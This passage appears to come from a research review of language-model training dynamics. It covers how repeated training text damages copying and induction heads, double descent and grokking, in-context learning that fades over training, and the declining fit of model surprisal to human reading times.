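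Harm was greatest at an intermediate number of repetitions. A large set repeated a few times is hard to memorise, and a tiny set takes little capacity. In between, a model can memorise the set, but only by giving up a large part of its capacity. Hernandez and colleagues illustrate why training might favour this. Suppose the model has a loss of 2.0 nats on everything. If it memorises the repeated 10% perfectly and its loss on the rest rises to 2.2, the average becomes

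0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98,

which is slightly better. This explains why the exchange would pay, but not why memorising so little text should cost so much capacity. The later fall in test loss may occur because memorised tokens produce almost no gradient, which leaves new text to determine most of each update.

Repeated training text harmed copying more than general prediction. Models trained with 3% repeated text, at the most harmful frequency, did as well on the test set as ordinary models at most 15% smaller. On a paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times, they did only as well as ordinary models up to three times smaller. Their prefix-matching scores also fell, to the level of models about a third smaller on average. A two-layer model assigned "ley" a probability of 92% at the second "Dursley" after ordinary training, but only 10% after training with repeated text.

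These results support a link between induction heads and copying, but the damage was not specific to induction heads. One-layer models, which cannot form the usual induction circuit, also copied names much less reliably after training on repeated text. Given "Pot" in the last three appearances of "Potters", the ordinary one-layer model gave "ters" a probability above 97%, while the one trained on repeated text gave it less than 4%. Most of the comparisons are between finished models, so they do not show whether existing induction heads broke down while the test loss was rising.

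### What later studies of repetition add

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with training lengths matched to model size, again taking 10% of the training tokens from repeated documents. The final loss was highest at an intermediate number of repetitions, typically about 3% higher than without repetition. Loss falls so slowly with extra computation that the increase in the worst-affected model with 344 million parameters was in effect equivalent to wasting a third of its training. The most harmful number of repetitions was about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters and 155 for the one with 344 million.

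That curve plots final loss against the number of repetitions, so its peak does not mean the loss rose during any one run. Chudnovsky and colleagues also found such a peak in linear regression with duplicated examples. Attention heads are therefore not necessary for this kind of harm, though they may still affect its size in language models.

Repeating a whole small corpus produces a clearer rise in loss over time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Its held-out loss was lowest, at 4.015 nats, on the 16th pass through the data and rose from then until the 100th. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones moved the minimum to the 28th pass and lowered it to 3.841 nats. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated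 Data* (2026) used only 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. The loss reached its minimum after about five passes and had risen by 2.7 to 2.8 nats by the 32nd.

The second corpus had far less text per parameter, which probably explains much of the difference. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that repetition does more harm when models are larger or corpora are smaller, and that the harm grows faster than the number of repetitions. With much larger corpora, a few passes do little harm. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite earlier research in which about four passes were nearly as good as new text.

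Double descent is a fall, rise and second fall in test loss. It can occur over training time, as in the runs with 90% repetition, or across separate models or datasets. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) finds that, across datasets of different sizes, it starts when the data exceed what the model can memorise. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in ordinary studies of language-model scaling. There is little reason to expect it in a single pass over well-deduplicated text, although some duplicates always remain.

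Double descent over training time resembles grokking, in which a network fits its training data and only much later starts to do well on held-out cases. The best-known examples are small networks that learn arithmetic from an incomplete table of answers. By contrast, the models of Hernandez and colleagues already predicted new text fairly well before memorisation made them worse, and they received new text throughout training.

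Held-out loss can rise without a model becoming less useful. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of training after pretraining, found that more passes over a small set of worked solutions raised both held-out loss and accuracy on reasoning tasks. The models became more confident, and confident mistakes add heavily to the loss even when the final answers improve. This finding may not apply to repeated text in pretraining.

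### When in-context learning fades

A model can lose an ability even when training is stable and the loss isn't rising. Singh, Chan and colleagues showed this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). On their synthetic data, a model could find an item's label either by reading it from the context or by remembering it from earlier training. The models first learned to use the context, then switched to relying on memory, while the training loss kept falling.

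The change showed up on a different test, which reassigned labels so that only the context gave the right answer. Performance on this test improved and later declined. The training loss rewards a correct label regardless of how the model finds it, so nothing in training prevented the decline. Penalising large weights helped preserve in-context learning.

The two methods cooperate as well as compete. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found that in the final method, which replaces in-context learning, the model remembers which label belongs to an item but still needs that label to be present in the sequence. This method shares parts of its circuit with in-context learning, and in their setting in-context learning could not develop quickly without it.

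In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied a similar change in models trained to infer a linear function from examples. When the training data contained an intermediate number of different functions, the models first learned a general method and then specialised in the functions they had seen. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to the trade-off between loss and complexity in the free-energy formula, and their LLC estimates support that account.

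There is no comparable evidence that large language models lose in-context learning during ordinary pretraining. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tracked circuits in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. The heads performing a given function changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. A decline in one head's score is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the function that head performed.

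The training data may explain the difference. In the synthetic tasks, the model sees the same classes or functions so often that it can memorise them. Ordinary text keeps introducing names and phrases the model has never seen, and copying remains useful for those. If this explanation is right, in-context learning should be most at risk when a model trains for a long time on narrow data.

### Better prediction, worse fit to readers

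One decline does occur in ordinary pretraining: the worsening fit to human reading times that Aoyama and Wilcox found after the transition. A word's loss, which psycholinguists call its surprisal, should be high where people read slowly. Aoyama and Wilcox fitted reading times with a regression that included surprisal and with one that did not, and measured fit by

ΔLL = LL(with surprisal) − LL(without surprisal),

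where LL is the logarithm of the probability that the regression gives to the observed times. A fall in ΔLL means that surprisal adds less information about readers.

Earlier research had placed the best fit at about two billion training tokens. That is close to when Pythia's induction heads form, so Pythia alone could not show whether the best fit depended on the number of tokens or on the transition. Aoyama and Wilcox therefore trained small models with different batch sizes, which changed when the transition happened. The best fit moved with the transition, except on one set of reading data. That set has known errors, but they may not explain why it differs.

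Induction heads are unlikely to be the only reason the models came to fit readers less well. The fit also declined in a one-layer model, which cannot form the usual induction circuit, but not in a model without attention layers. Penalising copying during training almost eliminated prefix matching but had mixed effects on the fit. Some decline often remained even when syntactic attention was penalised.

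The decline in fit to human reading times may come from what models learn about rare words. Earlier studies found that larger models predict names and other uncommon words more easily than reading times suggest, and that this difference between model sizes appears after about two billion tokens. A model that has seen a name thousands of times may assign it a high probability where a reader still slows down. In that case, the fit worsens because the model predicts better, and the loss it was trained to reduce has not risen.
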